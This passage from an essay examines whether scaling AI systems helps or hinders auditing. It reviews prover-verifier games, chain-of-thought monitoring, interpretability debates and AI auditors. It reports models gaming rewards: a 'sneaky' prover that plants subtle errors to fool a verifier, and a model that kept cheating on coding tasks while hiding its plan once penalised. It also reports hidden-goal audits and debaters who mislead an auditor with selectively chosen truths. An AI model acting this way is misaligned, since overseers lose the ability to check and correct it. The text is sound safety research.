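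The language models that attempted the proofs were weak by present standards, so they must have failed on many correct specifications, and the difference doesn't show that nine in ten of the accepted specifications were wrong. But tests can also accept a specification that is wrong about an untested case. The true share of good specifications could lie anywhere between the two figures, and narrowing the range requires better proofs or careful reading.

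*CLEVER* (Thakur et al., 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems. A model reads an English description, writes a formal specification, and must prove that specification equivalent to a hidden one. It must then write code and prove that the code meets the hidden specification, so it can't make the task easier by writing a weak specification.

This only works if the hidden specification is right. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of this kind of benchmark, corrected errors in CLEVER and found a weakness in how CLEVER scores specifications. By then, agents based on Claude Code had the best results on the verified parts of both CLEVER and VERINA, so the low 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

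These benchmarks support the view that learning will produce the code and the proofs, and increasingly the first draft of the specification. They don't show that people can stop reading specifications, because each benchmark scores a model against an answer that somebody has already accepted. A hospital that wants software for a new drug pump has no such answer, so somebody still has to read the specification that a model writes.

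## Whether scaling makes systems easier or harder to audit

Anyone who relies on a specification that an AI system wrote should probably examine the system too. Scaling systems up for performance might also make them easier to inspect. Auditability would then improve without separate work, and the bitter lesson would in effect apply to it. If scaling makes inspection harder, people who want auditability will have to work on it separately, perhaps giving up some performance.

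### What people can understand and what machines can check

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) classifies methods for analysing a neural network by who can use the result and whether the result is final.

| | People can understand it | A machine can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and final | (empty) | Formal proof |
| Uncertain and open to revision | Interpretability | Formal heuristic argument |

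A proof checker can confirm a formal proof that no person could follow. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what the parts of a network do, but a later experiment can overturn their explanation. Christiano and colleagues give no example of an argument that is both formally proven and understandable to people. The two-case proof about a tiny steering network would be one, but nobody has such a short proof about a large network.

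A heuristic argument is a calculation that fills gaps in our knowledge with default guesses. The main default is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Suppose an infusion pump gives an overdose only when two faults occur together, and each occurs on one input in a thousand. If we assume by default that the faults are independent, we would estimate one overdose per million inputs. Testers would need about 3 million trials without an overdose to support that figure. But if an engineer notices that a low battery causes both faults, the estimate could rise to one in a thousand. A machine could check every step of such an argument, and the conclusion could still be badly wrong. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no general estimator that met all the conditions they thought a reasonable one should.

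The progress of neural-network verifiers shows that the right-hand column benefits from computation, though these verifiers can still prove little about the networks that perform best. Whether people's understanding also improves is a separate question. One of the clearest experiments on it used school mathematics.

### Right answers that people can't follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school problems, at first rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

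In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They could do this reliably with solutions from the starting model, but with solutions from the trained model they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors. Their performance fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a checker is most useful.

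The alternative was to train the model, called the prover, alongside a much smaller model called the verifier. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. These solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the next verifier's training data, which made it less likely to accept the same kinds of errors.

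In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round states these relationships correctly, but then multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, and concludes that the father is 75. Someone skimming the solution could easily miss the error.

By the end of training, people could judge the prover's helpful solutions as accurately as the starting model's. But the prover's accuracy had improved only half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". A later paper puts accuracy at about 60 per cent for the prover and 80 per cent for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

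This is good evidence that training for performance can make a system's work harder to check, and that training for checkability can prevent this with some loss of performance. But the evidence comes from one set of easy problems, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable. Their method also needs problems with known answers, which an auditor of a new hospital model wouldn't have.

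The size of the verifier mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but readability was again poor. The researchers couldn't rule out poor tuning as the cause. If the lower limit is real, it is a problem for human auditors, because the gap between them and the provers will widen as provers grow.

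### Separating the solver from the explainer

The legibility tax may come from asking one model both to get the answer right and to make its work easy to check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a solver for accuracy alone and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer.

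| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This fits the division between finding answers and checking them, because developers can scale the solver without needing its solutions to be readable. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and report only that they generally became shorter and more structured. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

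In this experiment, a translation counts as faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, even if its reasoning is completely different. That definition works for arithmetic, since anyone who can follow the new reasoning can accept the answer. But it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why a system recommended one drug supplier over another, because the translator could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

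### Reasoning that models write down

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, argues that people or other models could read this text for signs that a system intends to misbehave, but it calls the opportunity fragile.

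Auditors could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning if developers changed what they reward in training, or if they adopted designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words. A 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI shows how a change in rewards can have this effect. A weaker model could often detect a stronger one cheating on programming tasks because the stronger model wrote about its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised such thoughts in training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

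Scaling can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the written reasoning. On most of the tasks they studied, larger models depended less on it. But *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites later work showing that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation.

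These findings are compatible. A small model might have to write out a plan for breaking into a hospital's network, while a much larger one might not. As models improve, they could do more tasks without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for developers to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. They would also have to keep the reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it. A translator that preserved only the final answer would be useless, since the monitor has to check the reasoning.

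In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. One case doesn't establish a trend, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that reasoning will automatically become more readable as models become more capable.

Developers can at least track the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes easy-to-run measures of legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text includes the steps that lead to the answer. A capable language model scores both, so a high legibility score is only as reliable as that model's ability to predict what people can follow.

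### Where readable models lose little or nothing

A model can be both accurate and readable. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that developers often don't need black boxes for tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system whose workings are secret.

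Rudin argues that many different models often fit a table of data almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues added in 2023 that noisy data tend to produce more such models. For example, whether someone gets arrested depends partly on events that no column records, so a complicated model can predict it little better than a simple one.

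Later tests have mostly supported Rudin, but readable models may not keep their advantage. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, which predicted more accurately than earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. The bitter lesson now seems to apply to the kind of data Rudin works with, although a small gain in accuracy may not be worth losing a model that a judge can read in ten seconds.

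Rudin's claim also covers only part of what people want to audit. A camera image is a grid of colour values, and no single value means "pedestrian". Engineers could still use a readable model to decide whether to brake, but its inputs would come from a network they couldn't read.

### Bigger explainers and bigger puzzles

Scaling might help people understand black boxes. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of what activated each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller network. They scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. More capable explainers got better scores, but the method worked less well on the neurons of larger networks.

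Models may also become better at describing their own internal states as their general capability grows. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that its researchers had inserted the internal pattern for a concept into its Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The most capable models generally did best, but even the best identified the concept only about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings, which is too unreliable for auditing.

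### Safety scores that rise with capability

If many aspects of safety improve with scale, auditability might be among them. Richard Ren and colleagues tested that premise in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how closely safety benchmark results followed that score across dozens of models.

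Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness, closely tracked models' general capabilities and rose with training compute. Other benchmarks tracked capabilities only weakly, and more capable models did worse on a test that rewards lacking hazardous knowledge. The researchers concluded that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

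A correlation between scale and benchmark scores can't establish that a benchmark measures safety. A larger model may do better on a truthfulness test because it knows more facts, which is little evidence of whether it would lie when lying was to its advantage. The models in the study also differed in more than size, since developers often give their newest models more safety training. Both problems weaken a more optimistic reading of the study, in which the bitter lesson applies to assurance artifacts and, if truthfulness improves with scale, nobody has to work on it separately.

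None of this measures auditability directly. A hospital's model could give the right dose more often each year, and score higher for truthfulness, while its reasons became harder for a pharmacist to check, as happened with the mathematics solutions. To find out whether scaling helps auditors, researchers would have to plant errors in the work of small and large models and compare how many the auditors find.

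### Potts and Soares on interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to people who think the bitter lesson dooms interpretability. By his account, they argue that interpretability leads to customised designs full of human knowledge, and that scaled-up simple systems will beat those designs.

Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, denies that studying a network has to produce that kind of design. His example is positional encoding, the way a language model represents word order. Early versions gave each position its own fixed label. Researchers studied how networks used these labels, found their limits, and devised schemes that scaled better, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scaling the old scheme alone wouldn't have been enough, and the new schemes contained no human knowledge about the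 subject of the text.

This is a good reply to the objection he set out to answer. But his example shows that understanding can improve performance, while an auditor needs work on performance to produce understanding. A better positional encoding lets a model read a longer medical file without making it any clearer why the model recommends surgery.

Potts thinks interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer yet, though he expects it to help in the long run. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by examining the network's internals. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams of people and AIs looking for its weaknesses. He would also invest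 seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the bitter lesson in 2023. He thinks it suggests that the fastest way to build more powerful AI systems will continue to reveal little about how they work, though it leaves open whether there is anything to learn about how they solve problems. On this view, systems will by default become more powerful faster than they become easier to audit.

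Soares also expects that researchers who learn enough about a system to direct it safely will learn how to make it more capable, and probably learn that first. This gives companies a commercial reason to fund interpretability, as Potts's example suggests. Soares is not reassured, because the resulting systems would again outpace anyone's understanding of them.

To meet Soares's high standard for understanding a trained network, researchers might write small programs by hand that do part of what it does, or predict strange failures before anyone observes them. Several teams with such a record could give a regulator competing theories to choose between. Without theories of that quality, he thinks, officials will hear a jumble of claims about good behaviour and clever safeguards and be unable to tell which are sound.

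Potts and Soares agree that the field needs more theory, but disagree about whether to expect it soon. Potts points out that networks should be easier to study than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists study living things and aren't discouraged. That is encouraging, but people built only the architecture and the training procedure. Training produced the parameters, which auditors find hard to read.

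### Could AI systems do the auditing?

A model can act as an auditor. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes models trained to point out errors in summaries. People found flaws much more often when they could read these critiques. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, and scale improved their critiques more than their summaries. This is some of the best evidence that computation can help auditors keep up with the systems they audit.

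The same project suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express as criticism. A model might rate a summary as poor without saying what is wrong with it, which leaves the human reader with nothing to check.

When an AI auditor reports a specific flaw, people can often confirm it without trusting the auditor. For example, if it reports that a hospital model assumes doors that open outwards, somebody can check the doors. A report that it found nothing wrong is harder to use, because the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed or withheld a flaw.

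Testers can measure how much an auditor misses by planting faults. If an auditor finds all of 300 randomly chosen faults, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 per cent of faults of that kind. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an AI agent that tried to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Newer auditors may do far better, but testers can plant only faults they have thought of, so even a high score supports much less trust in an auditor's ability to find new kinds of fault than familiar ones.

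As with separately written programs, a second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Scaling could therefore improve each auditor while making a second one less useful.

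An audited system might also learn to fool its auditor, as the sneaky prover did. In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, 8,000 training steps were not enough for any of the attacks to fool verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation. This favours using more computation for auditing, though the researchers tried only a few kinds of attack.

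A system could also mislead an auditor with true statements. Christiano and colleagues show that a heuristic estimate can get worse if someone selects which arguments to present, a weakness that valid proofs don't have.

Letting a second system argue the other side doesn't always solve the problem. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an auditor wants the total of 300 hidden numbers, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1. The true total is zero, and the auditor assumes that the numbers it hasn't seen sum to zero. Two debaters take turns revealing numbers, one showing only +2s and the other only −1s. After 100 turns each, the revealed numbers total +200 and −100, so the auditor estimates the total at +100, even though both debaters have told the truth. The auditor could correct for this if it knew how the debaters chose what to reveal, but an outside auditor often won't know that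 about the system it is examining.

People could trust an AI auditor's clean verdict more if the auditor had to supply a proof that a small checker could confirm. Where no proof is possible, they would need to examine how its developers trained and tested it, preferably with auditors from a different company. An AI system could help with that examination, but people would then need grounds for trusting that system too. Eventually someone has to rely on evidence they can check without such help, such as a planted fault whose location they already know.
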